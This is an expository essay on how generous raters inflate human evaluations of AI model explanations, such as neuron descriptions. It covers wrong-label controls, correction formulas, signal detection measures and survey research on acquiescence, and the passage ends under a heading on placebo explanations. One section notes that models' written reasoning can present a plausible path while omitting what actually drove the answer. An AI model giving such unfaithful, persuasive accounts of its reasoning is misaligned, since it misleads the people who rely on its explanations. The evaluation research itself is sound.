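# Baselines and Rater Generosity in Human Evaluations of Model Explanations

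## What people are asked when they evaluate an explanation

In human evaluations of model explanations, people judge whether an account of what an AI model does is a good one. A common type of explanation describes a neuron, one of the many small numerical units in a language model. Each neuron takes a high value (it "activates") on some pieces of text and stays near zero on the rest. Researchers collect the passages on which one neuron activates most strongly, and a second language model writes a few words about what they have in common. A person, the rater, then sees the passages and the description and says whether the description fits. For example, a rater who sees passages mostly from contracts and court opinions, with the description "responds to legal terms", says yes.

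In a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found that human raters are most often asked to look at strongly activating examples and judge whether a description is correct and plausible. But a rater who approves one description might also have approved "formal prose", "words that create an obligation" or, late in a long session, almost anything. An approval rate of 76% is hard to interpret until someone has shown the same raters wrong descriptions and counted how many of those they approve.

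Rater generosity means approving of explanations more than their accuracy warrants, whatever the cause. One cause is acquiescence, the tendency to answer "agree" or "yes" regardless of the statement. Other causes have little to do with the rater's temperament. An explanation can be too vague to be wrong, or the rater's screen can omit the evidence that would have exposed a mistake. Raters also include language models, which now do much of this judging because they are cheap.

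### Explanations and question formats

Neuron descriptions are one of several kinds of explanation. A single neuron often activates on unrelated things, so much recent work describes features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal activity using a few active components out of many. Each component is a feature and is described in the same way as a neuron. Other explanations concern one output at a time. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers highlights (marks on the input words that supposedly mattered), free-text explanations, and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out on the way to its answer). For image classifiers, the equivalent of a highlight is a heatmap laid over the picture.

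The questions vary at least as much as the explanations, and the format decides how much room there is for generosity.

Agreement scales leave the most to the rater's judgment. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had 216 people rate explanations of recommendations on six dimensions, with about 17 people rating each explanation. Average ratings differed clearly between the kinds of explanation, but agreement between individual raters was only 0.04 to 0.11 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Averaging over many people can evidently detect a difference in style even when any two of them hardly agree about the same explanation. The wording of a scale can also favor higher scores. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model compares a generated feature description with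 a reference description on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as a correct match, and the instructions tell it to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. That may be a sensible way to allow for differences in phrasing, but it also makes the scoring slightly more generous.

A yes-or-no question removes the ambiguous middle of a rating scale, but raters are still tempted to say yes. Some designs split the question into smaller judgments. The model judge in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) first decides whether each activating snippet matches the description, then scores how specific the description is, with a warning to be conservative about words such as "things" or "terms", which would match nearly any snippet.

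Ranking replaces the yes-or-no question with a comparison. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), the judge sees two descriptions of one neuron and picks the more accurate one or declares a tie. The judge is instructed not to prefer a description merely for its length. The weakness of ranking is that it doesn't show whether either description is accurate. Two equally inaccurate descriptions can tie, just as two equally good ones can, and the winner may only be less wrong than its rival.

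When people choose among several options, their accuracy can be compared with a known chance level. *HIVE*, a framework by Kim, Meister and colleagues for testing explanations of image classifiers, used two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in the prediction. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions with four explanations and had to find the correct one. Someone who learns nothing from the explanations would get a quarter of the four-way choices right by chance, however agreeable they are.

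The remaining format is prediction. In forward simulation, a person sees only the input and the explanation and has to predict the model's output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that tests whether people can use a model's own explanation to predict its behaviour in counterfactual cases. For features, the task is to sort texts. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a language-model judge gets a description of a feature and 25 short texts, and marks those it expects to activate the feature. Ten of the texts strongly activate it and 15 are drawn at random. Even here the raw score needs a baseline, because a judge that marked every text would score 40% and one that marked none would score 60%. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so either strategy scores 50%.

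### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whatever the format, a favourable answer could be evidence of an explanation's plausibility or of its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction, which much later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reasoned. If it does not, its persuasiveness makes matters worse.

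An explanation can have either property without the other. A model can give a faithful account of the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, or a persuasive account that leaves out what drove the answer. The same paper cites studies in which people found models' explanations of themselves persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. Written reasoning is especially prone to this because it reads like a derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such text can omit factors that affected the answer while presenting a valid path to it.

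Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Their reason was that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. This seems right for a paragraph about why a model refused a loan, because the rater has only the paragraph and the decision, with nothing from inside the model to compare them with.

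The legal neuron is a less clear case, because the rater checks the description against evidence from inside the model, the passages that activate the neuron. Feldhus and Kopf also list studies in which people judge whether a feature's effect on the model's output matches its description, and they count this as a human-centred measure of faithfulness. So the blanket prohibition looks too strong for explanations of a model's parts. But the rating bears on faithfulness only to the extent that the rater sees a fair sample of what the neuron does, and only if the rater would have rejected a description that did not match.

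Measuring what people do with an explanation, instead of what they think of it, also doesn't establish whether the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation heatmaps unconvincing, reject those answers, and make better decisions. The explanations are useful even though they misrepresent which words mattered to the model.

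### Controls, from easy to hard

A check on an explanation is useful only if it can count against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this as a requirement for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are pairs of models in which one describes an internal state in words and the other reconstructs the state from those words. For example, an NLA may report that a model is deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be unfaithful. When people rate explanations, the check can meet this requirement by including cases where the right answer is no. The cases in use vary greatly in how hard it is to tell that the answer is no.

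The easiest comparison is with no explanation. It suits studies that measure something other than people's judgment of the explanation, such as how often they catch a model's mistakes. It rules out the possibility that people would have done as well using only the input and their own knowledge. It makes no sense for the legal neuron, because without a description there is nothing to approve. Kim and colleagues also left it out and compared their results with chance instead. They had hidden the names of the predicted classes so that participants could not use what they already knew, and a group without explanations would have had no relevant information.

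A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. It might be a statement that the system weighed the relevant factors, or a heatmap unrelated to the network. If people trust a model more with a placebo than with no explanation, then some of the benefit of real explanations comes from merely having something that looks like an explanation. If a real explanation does better than the placebo, its presence alone can't account for all of its benefit.

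For descriptions of neurons and features, the easy baseline to beat is the random-label control, in which raters judge a randomly drawn description in the same way as the real one. For example, a rater might see a page of contract law with the random description "responds to the names of rivers". Anyone who approves that is barely reading, so the control rules out raters approving everything, but little else. It can be even easier to beat if the random label comes from a word list and the real one from a language model, because raters can then tell them apart by style without looking at the passages.

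A swapped-label control closes that loophole. It assigns real descriptions to the wrong neurons, so the set as a whole keeps the same fluency, length and general quality, and only the match is broken. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) did something similar to a classifier that matches written rationales with claims. When rationales were paired with claims at random, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.17, around the chance level of 0.125 (one in eight), as it should be if the classifier relies on content. The control has two limitations when people do the rating. First, a vague description can still fit after the swap, since "formal written English" describes many neurons. Second, a drop after swapping shows that the explanation carried some information about its own item, but not necessarily the information it is supposed to carry. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmaps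 would pass the control even though none of them is faithful, because shuffling them among the items would stop the punctuation from marking the wrong answers and so make users' decisions worse.

The near-miss control, a fluent description that is wrong in one relevant detail, is the hardest. Suppose the neuron activates on words that impose a duty, such as "shall" and "must", in both contracts and cookbooks. Then "responds to legal terms" is a near miss, and a rater who sees mostly contracts will probably accept it. Near misses rule out the possibility that raters approve any description on roughly the right topic. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which scores models' explanations of their answers about images, used a language model to generate wrong answers that were visually plausible and were not synonyms of the right one. These made the test harder than the original multiple-choice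 options did and lowered the scores for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Raters cannot reject some nearly correct descriptions from the inputs they are shown. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron activates on only the first three. A rater who sees only those three would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because both descriptions fit all of them. But the other three pictures also show animals, and the neuron does not activate on them. Showing raters only strongly activating inputs measures recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers, but not precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. "Animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

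Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already proposed the stricter reading, on which a description claims that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that mention the concept. By that standard, even the most confident descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, had high error rates. A rater who approves "animal" raises the final count by being generous, but the rater is not at fault. The remedy is to show raters inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, such as the one about the bear.

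All of these controls alter or remove the explanation and leave the network unchanged. Researchers can instead randomise the network's weights, run the explanation method as usual, and check whether it still produces convincing explanations of a network that has learned nothing. This tests the method rather than the raters' generosity. A method could fail even with strict raters if parts of a random network really do respond to simple patterns, and generous raters could approve wrong descriptions of a network that has learned a great deal.

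### From approval to the share that is correct

How much the choice of control matters is a question of simple arithmetic. Let *t* be the share of a method's explanations that are correct. Let TA, the true-acceptance rate, be the share of correct explanations that raters approve, and FA, the false-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect ones that they approve. The approval rate *p* that a study observes is then a mixture:

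*p* = *t* × TA + (1 − *t*) × FA

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* − FA) / (TA − FA)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation, with different symbols, to correct scores from language-model judges. It traces the inverted form to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect tests. Its limiting case is a judge that approves everything. TA and FA are then both 1, *p* is 1 whatever the value of *t*, and the formula divides zero by zero. The result should be undefined, because the approvals give no information about *t*.

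Suppose raters in a study approve 76% of a method's explanations and 90% of explanations known to be correct. The researchers check for generosity with random labels, and raters approve only 10% of them. With FA = 0.10, *t* = 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.825, which is higher than the raw approval rate. Another team runs the check with the same raters and explanations but uses near misses instead of random labels. Raters approve 70% of the near misses, so *t* = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, although the method's raw approval rate is still 76%.

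| Wrong explanations used to measure FA | FA | Implied share correct | Change in that share if *p* moves by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.10 | 0.825 | 1.25 points |
| Half random labels, half near misses | 0.40 | 0.72 | 2 points |
| Near misses | 0.70 | 0.30 | 5 points |

The right FA to use is the one for the errors the method makes. A language model that has just read twenty passages of contract law is more likely to write a description that is too broad, or one that names the topic when the neuron tracks a grammatical form, than to write "the names of rivers". Feldhus and Kopf report that models that write descriptions tend to produce overly broad and generic summaries. The relevant FA is therefore nearer to the bottom of the table than the top, though how near has to be measured for each method. A low acceptance rate for random labels suggests that raters were paying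 attention, but it is weak evidence of how many approved descriptions are right.

In the last column, raters approve near misses almost as readily as correct descriptions, so the difference TA − FA is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. If the near-miss rate had been 0.65 instead of 0.70, the estimate would have been 0.44 instead of 0.30, and at 0.76 it would have been zero. A negative estimate is also possible, and usually means that the rates come from material unlike the explanations under study. The 0.30 therefore shows that the observed approval is compatible with a method that is wrong most of the time, but it is not a precise replacement for 0.825.

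The same quantities determine whether the raw approval rate overstates a method's quality. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when *t* is below a turning point, FA / (FA + 1 − TA) in the present notation, and too low when *t* is above it. In the example, the turning point is 0.5 with random-label errors and 0.875 with near-miss errors, so with near-miss errors all but very good methods would look better than they are.

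When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can make most reports of it false. In a separate study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine crowd workers label each of 300 pictures for plain, unambiguous concepts such as "lizard" and measured an error rate of about 13%. If workers erred at that rate whether or not a picture contained a lizard, and 1% of pictures contained one, they would report lizards in nearly 14% of pictures, with about fifteen false reports for every true one. This would happen even if workers had no particular tendency to say yes, because pictures without lizards far outnumber pictures with them.

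### Telling good from bad, and being ready to say yes

TA and FA are enough for recovering *t*. They do not say why raters approve so many near misses, and two quite different reasons are possible: the raters cannot tell the near misses from the correct descriptions, or they can tell to some extent but say yes unless something is glaringly wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for deciding whether a listener has heard a faint tone, separates the two. It assumes that each explanation produces some degree of apparent fit in the rater's mind, higher on average for correct explanations, and that the rater says yes when the fit exceeds a threshold. In the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, discriminability is

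*d′* = *z*(TA) − *z*(FA)

and the criterion is

*c* = −½ [*z*(TA) + *z*(FA)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that raters cannot tell good from bad at all. A *c* of 0 means no lean, and a negative *c* means a lean towards yes.

For TA = 0.90 and FA = 0.70, the *z* values are about 1.28 and 0.52, which gives *d′* ≈ 0.76 and *c* ≈ −0.90. The raters can only weakly distinguish correct descriptions from near misses, and they are strongly biased towards approval. If they discriminated equally well but had no bias, they would approve about 65% of correct descriptions and 35% of near misses. If 30% of the method's descriptions are correct, overall approval of the same descriptions would fall from 76% to 44%.

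These measures assume that apparent fit follows a normal curve for both correct and incorrect explanations, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the assumption of equal spread can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no data. Forced choice avoids the criterion because the rater compares the options with one another instead of deciding whether each is good enough. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes related measures of sensitivity and bias for explanations in recommender systems.

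Real figures can look worse than the invented ones. In the agreement task of Kim and colleagues, which used GradCAM heatmaps on photographs of birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the classifier's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.15 and a *c* of about −0.52. Participants were judging whether the prediction was right, so these are not false-acceptance rates for explanations, but they show the same pattern of participants accepting most of what they saw and hardly distinguishing right from wrong.

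People do not always lean towards yes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people could accept or reject a model's recommendation. When the model disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched in only 34% of cases where the model was right, and kept their answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The pooled figures are rough, but if a switch counts as a yes, they give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63, a lean towards no. These people probably leaned differently because they already had an opinion to defend, whereas few of the participants looking at bird heatmaps would have known one species from another.

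Reading *c* as a trait of the rater can mislead, because *c* also depends on which incorrect explanations are used. If the earlier example used random labels instead of near misses, with FA = 0.10, *d′* would be about 2.56 and *c* would be exactly 0. The same raters who seemed eager to agree would now appear neutral, even though the unchanged TA of 0.90 indicates that their threshold has not moved. *c* changes because it is measured from the midpoint between correct and incorrect explanations, and near misses resemble correct explanations much more than random labels do. A strongly negative *c* on near misses may therefore reflect a reasonable threshold applied to incorrect explanations that are hard to tell from correct ones. To find out how much of the approval comes from a preference for saying "yes", a researcher has to keep the evidence fixed and change only which answer counts as agreement.

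## Survey experiments on the tendency to agree

To separate people's beliefs from their tendency to agree, survey researchers randomly split a sample into two groups and show one group a claim and the other its opposite. Agreeing with the claim expresses the same belief as disagreeing with its opposite. Because the groups were formed at random, the share of the first group that agrees should be about equal to the share of the second that disagrees. If people agree more readily than they disagree, the first share will be larger.

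The reversed statement has to be a real opposite of the original. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) illustrate the design in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* with a statement that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding, and a reversed version that says they "rarely" do. Someone who thinks it happens about half the time can honestly disagree with both. Such people lower the share who agree with the first statement and raise the share who disagree with the second, which hides some of the acquiescence.

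Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025) used reversed statements on a large scale in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. In six surveys in the United States and China they asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, many of them taken from earlier studies, and wrote a negated version of each. One claim was that the director of the FBI had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server on 28 October 2016, which he had. In the original wording, 64% of people agreed. In the negated wording, only 22% disagreed. ("Not sure" counted as not believing the claim in both versions.)

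To get one estimate from two such shares, Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence adds as much to the first as it takes from the second. Let *b* be the true share of believers and *s* the push from acquiescence. Then

*E*₁ = *b* + *s* and *E*₂ = *b* − *s*

where *E*₁ is the share endorsing the claim in the original wording and *E*₂ the share endorsing it in the negated one. So *b* is the average of the two shares and *s* is half the difference between them. For the FBI claim, *b* is 43% and *s* is 21 points. The assumption of equal pushes is untested, as Hill and Roberts acknowledge, and they recommend publishing the results for each wording alongside the corrected estimate.

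On 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording gave the higher estimate of belief. The gap between the two wordings was tiny for some claims, such as that the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon. Among the rumours and conspiracy theories, the largest gap was 43 points, for the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, which the researchers had put to people in China. Hill and Roberts describe the worst cases as overestimates of 40 and 50 percentage points, but these figures seem to be the full gap between the wordings. By their equations, the original wording overestimates belief by half the gap.

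Even a little acquiescence can distort an estimate when few people hold the belief. In the original wording, 24% of people agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while responses to the negated wording implied that 12% held this view. If 5% of a population believed something and acquiescence added 10 points, two thirds of the apparent believers would have agreed only because of the question format. Acquiescence would similarly distort ratings of a method that rarely produces a correct explanation.

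Imperfect negations don't seem to explain the gaps. For the 35 questions where the negation was unambiguous, usually because it only added or removed the word "not", every gap was in the direction of acquiescence, and the average bias was 8.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the other questions. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions didn't remove the bias.

### Which findings survived the correction

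The 2023 paper also reported that acquiescence was highest among very conservative and very liberal people, younger people, and people with less education or weaker numerical skills. The link with politics affected research on belief in invented news stories. People seemed more likely to believe stories that flattered their politics, but for the best-known invented stories this relationship was 45% weaker in the negated wording.

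In January 2025 Hill and Roberts published a correction. The survey company had recorded missing education as −3105 for 14 people, and the analysis had treated that number as a real value. Correcting the data for those 14 people, out of 2,055 in that survey, reversed the result. In the corrected data, people with more education acquiesced more, which contradicts decades of earlier findings.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), who had spotted the error, then tested whether the new result was real in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on Lucid, the online platform used for the original data, and 3,036 people on Bovitz, a panel with a record of better responses. At Bovitz they could check the education people reported against the company's profiles. They added eight claims about the 2024 presidential campaign to the original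 ones about 2016, and scored belief as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and disbelief as 0. The average gap between the wordings was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 in the new Lucid sample and 4.9 at Bovitz. The gap widened with education in both Lucid samples, but not at Bovitz.

The most likely explanation is that some people on Lucid click through surveys for the money and also claim degrees they don't have. In the original data, about 35% of people reporting a postgraduate degree agreed that the Clinton Foundation had bought $137 million in illegal arms, while responses to the negated version implied that about 14% believed it. This group was also the most likely to endorse false stories that favored the opposing party, so partisanship is an unlikely cause.

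| Finding in the 2023 paper | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| People endorse a claim more often when endorsing it means agreeing | Stands, and Cruz and colleagues replicated it on both panels |
| Size of the gap on claims about American elections | Depends on the sample: with the same set of claims in 2025, 11.7 points on Lucid and 4.9 at Bovitz |
| Less educated people acquiesce more | Falls: the corrected data show the opposite, and Bovitz shows no relationship |
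| People acquiesce more on claims that suit their politics | The correction left it substantially unchanged |
| Younger people acquiesce more | The correction left it substantially unchanged |
| Less numerate people acquiesce more | The estimate grew after the correction, but it is noisy |

The findings about politics, age and numeracy still depend on the Lucid sample that produced the spurious link with education, so they also need testing on better respondents.

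### Why people agree

The difference between the two panels suggests that low effort accounts for much of the gap. Saris and colleagues summarise the theory behind this, satisficing, which holds that people look for reasons to confirm a statement before reasons to reject it, so someone who cuts the process short stops at "agree". Careless people open a gap only if they prefer "true". Someone who clicks at random agrees half the time with either wording, which pulls both estimates towards 50% and leaves no gap between them.

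If raters approve explanations because they are making little effort, their approvals should come quickly, become more common late in a session and hardly depend on what the explanation says. Having them rate random labels as well would reveal this.

An older explanation is that people agree out of politeness. Some have an agreeable temperament and avoid friction. According to a related account, others take the statement for the researcher's own view and defer to someone of higher standing. Neither explanation can require an interviewer in the room, because Hill and Roberts found large gaps in online surveys. But a conversation does make it easy to suggest ideas to people.

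Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, showed the tendency to agree in cognitive interviews, which survey designers use to find out how people understand a draft question. One question was about judging people by their own actions rather than their families' actions. Interviewers asked some participants whether they had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers, an interpretation the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. They asked other participants whom they had pictured doing the judging. Across all the questions, the 41 people in the first group affirmed the unlikely interpretations more than five times as often as the 26 people in the second group volunteered them.

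A rater who reads "responds to legal terms" and has to say whether that is what the passages have in common is in a similar position. Part of the fivefold difference must come from recognition being easier than recall, as Conrad and colleagues point out, since a person may have had strangers vaguely in mind without thinking to mention them. Likewise, a rater who would never have come up with a description may sincerely find it apt after reading it. If politeness or deference also plays a role, approval should be higher when raters sit with the researcher or know that the researcher built the method, and lower when they work anonymously on descriptions from several unnamed sources.

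People may also say yes because they don't know the answer. Gaps were generally larger in China, where many of the claims were about American politics. But Cruz and colleagues found no relationship between acquiescence and a short test of political knowledge, and at Bovitz the wording mattered most when people had "not sure" as an option, which should have given uncertain people an alternative to agreeing. Uncertainty looks like a weaker explanation than low effort, at least for political claims. If it does affect people who rate explanations, approval should rise about equally for correct and incorrect descriptions as the material gets harder, for example when a neuron activates on fragments of computer code and the rater doesn't program.

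A more radical account is that people cannot understand a statement without at first accepting it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who took this idea from Spinoza, argues that acceptance is automatic and rejection is a second step that takes effort, so people will accept more statements when something else takes up their attention. *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* (Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Knowles and Condon in which people decided whether each word in 50 pairs of opposite traits described them. A consistent person would accept about half the words. People accepted more words under mental load, and they were slower to reject a word than to accept it.

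Hu and colleagues used a foreign language as the load. They gave 413 Italian speakers 100 personality traits in either Italian or English. In all three experiments, participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the difference was greater in English. In two of the three, participants also accepted more traits in English, even after the researchers excluded words that participants didn't know. The exception was the first experiment, where a programming error prevented the researchers from excluding those words.

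Slow rejection does not prove that acceptance came first, and later studies have cast doubt on the memory experiments behind Gilbert's theory. In these experiments, people read statements, learn whether each is true or false, and later try to remember which were true. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, found that people misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse only when the statements were plausible. When the statements were implausible, people more often misremembered true ones as false. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* replicated the effect, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and found that most of the effect came from people guessing in line with their expectations. The theory still has defenders. The essay *Belief* argues that people reason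 from information they accept under load, as they would from a belief.

The two accounts predict different errors in ratings of explanations. If Gilbert is right, hurried raters will accept more descriptions of every kind, including random ones. If people instead guess by plausibility, hurried raters shown a page of contract law will reject a random label such as "the names of rivers" but accept "legal terms", even if the neuron actually tracks words such as "shall" and "must". In that case, raters would look strict when tested with random labels but would still accept labels that are close but wrong.

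### Remedies

Reversed items are the only remedy that also measures the tendency to agree, but the results depend on how a researcher makes the correction. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) examined 160 tests of relationships between attitudes that political scientists measure with agree-disagree statements. Acquiescence severely distorted the size of some relationships and reversed the sign of others. Researchers can correct for it by balancing positive and negative statements or by modelling the bias statistically, but the estimated relationships were sensitive to both choices.

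This problem could easily arise in user studies of explanations. Suppose participants rate their agreement with "the explanation was clear" and "I trust the system". Participants who agree readily will score higher on both than those who don't, so the answers will correlate even if clarity has no effect on trust.

Many survey methodologists would rather replace agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones. Instead of asking whether people agree that "doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient", they would ask how often doctors do so, from never to always. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey by asking people about the same opinion twice, about an hour apart. They defined a question's quality as the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself, calculated as reliability times validity. Across 14 countries, two of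 the three questions about doctors had a quality of about 0.75 in the item-specific format and between 0.18 and 0.40 in the agree-disagree format. The third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, had a low quality in the item-specific format too (0.21) and a higher one in the agree-disagree format with the word "usually" (0.48). The researchers suspect that people didn't know the answer.

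Higher-quality answers do not necessarily reflect less acquiescence. In a second experiment, about people's jobs, item-specific answers had a quality of about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.6 when people said how true a statement was. Validity was close to 1 in both formats, so the format had hardly any systematic effect on answers, and the item-specific answers were better because they contained less random error.

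Other comparisons found smaller gains or none:

- *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the formats in a large American election survey, using questions about whether people feel they have political influence. Item-specific questions were only as reliable and valid as agree-disagree ones, even among the people most likely to acquiesce.
- The University of Wisconsin Survey Center (UWSC) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 64 people to one of two versions of a scale measuring trust in medical researchers. The agree-disagree version was more reliable, and neither version was more valid. For some questions, people given item-specific answers were more inclined to pick the last option.
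- A review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* (2022) counted three studies in which item-specific questions were more valid, none in which agree-disagree questions were, and six with no consistent difference. On reliability, five studies favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree-disagree questions and two found no difference. The review still recommends item-specific questions for most purposes.

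That recommendation seems reasonable, because the tallies favor it and the switch is easy to make. But the switch does not necessarily eliminate acquiescence, and lower endorsement in an experiment can have other explanations. The polling company YouGov found that 22% to 24% of Britons agreed that their government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, while 17% chose "too little" when the alternatives were "too much" and "about the right amount". YouGov attributes the difference to acquiescence, but the new question also offered a middle answer, which may have attracted some people who mildly preferred more help.

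Small changes to a yes-or-no question have even less effect. Smith (2009), in *Response Order and Response Balance Effects Experiments*, reported tests from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. One question was whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of an incurable patient who requests it. The share of yes answers rose from 66.2% to 71.3% when interviewers asked whether doctors "should or should not" be allowed to, although stating the negative option ought to have made it easier to say no. Yes answers rose similarly on a question about police violence, and putting "disagree" before "agree" made no meaningful difference to answers about birth control. Rewriting "does this description fit?" as "does this description fit or not?" is therefore unlikely to make raters stricter.

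Forced choice goes further by removing the option to agree. The American National Election Studies now show people both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true, then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats, though they think the confidence question may still need correcting. Their own multiple-choice version did not prove better, and nobody has an independent record of people's true beliefs to compare the formats against. Tasks in which raters pick the right explanation out of four avoid this problem because the researcher knows the answer.

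Attention checks only partly solve the problem. Hill and Roberts had already excluded people who failed theirs. Cruz and colleagues kept everyone and compared people by how many of three questions about a short text they answered correctly. On Lucid, the spurious link with education was weaker among people who got all three right, but a little of it remained. Recruiting from a better panel made a larger difference than screening people on Lucid.

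### From political beliefs to explanations

None of these gaps can serve as an estimate of how much acquiescence inflates ratings of explanations. Survey respondents answer from memory, often about politicians they love or hate, whereas a rater usually has the evidence on the screen and no stake in whether a neuron tracks legal terms. Those differences might make acquiescence smaller among raters, but long sessions, unfamiliar material and pay per item might make it larger. In 2025 the gap was more than twice as large on Lucid as at Bovitz, although both panels answered the same questions, so even a figure from one explanation study would be a poor guide to another with different raters. The surveys also measure agreement with bare statements, not the tendency to be persuaded by an empty reason, as people were in the photocopier experiment.

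The design transfers to evaluations of model explanations and is inexpensive. Half of the raters judge "this description fits the passages" and the other half judge "this description does not fit the passages". Suppose 76% agree with the first statement and 66% disagree with the second. On Hill and Roberts's assumption, the corrected approval rate is 71%, and acquiescence accounts for 5 points of the original 76%.

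The correction would not remove other forms of generosity. In the "pet" neuron example, a rater who has seen only the dogs and the cat will agree that "animal" fits and disagree that it doesn't, so the test detects no acquiescence even though the description is wrong. The test also misses raters who click at random, because they agree with half of the statements in both versions. Researchers have to include explanations they already know to be wrong to detect either problem.

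## User studies that include an empty or random explanation

### The photocopier experiment

Psychologists tested empty explanations long before anyone tried them on AI users. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. Two experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to start copying and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The empty reason is phrased as an explanation but adds no information, since everyone who uses a photocopier has to make copies.

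When the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, making the favour small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a small favour if given any reason, and that they start considering the reason itself when the favour is larger.

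The famous 93% compliance rate represents 14 of 15 people, compared with 9 of 15 among those who heard no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, calculated that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14. The theory also predicts a smaller effect for large favours, but that contrast is estimated at 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be chance. With small and large favours pooled, compliance was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the empty reason was half as effective as the real one. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

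Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, ran three more photocopier studies, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people complied less when the asker's reason was avoidable ("because I don't want to wait") than when the asker felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. The other two compared new reasons with requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced the original result. Folkes changed some of the wording, so these were only partial replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is plausible but, as Gelman points out, a much weaker claim than the popular lesson that any reason will do. Later researchers had good reason to borrow the design, but the 93% doesn't show how often people accept an empty explanation of an AI model.

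### Placebo explanations in two apps

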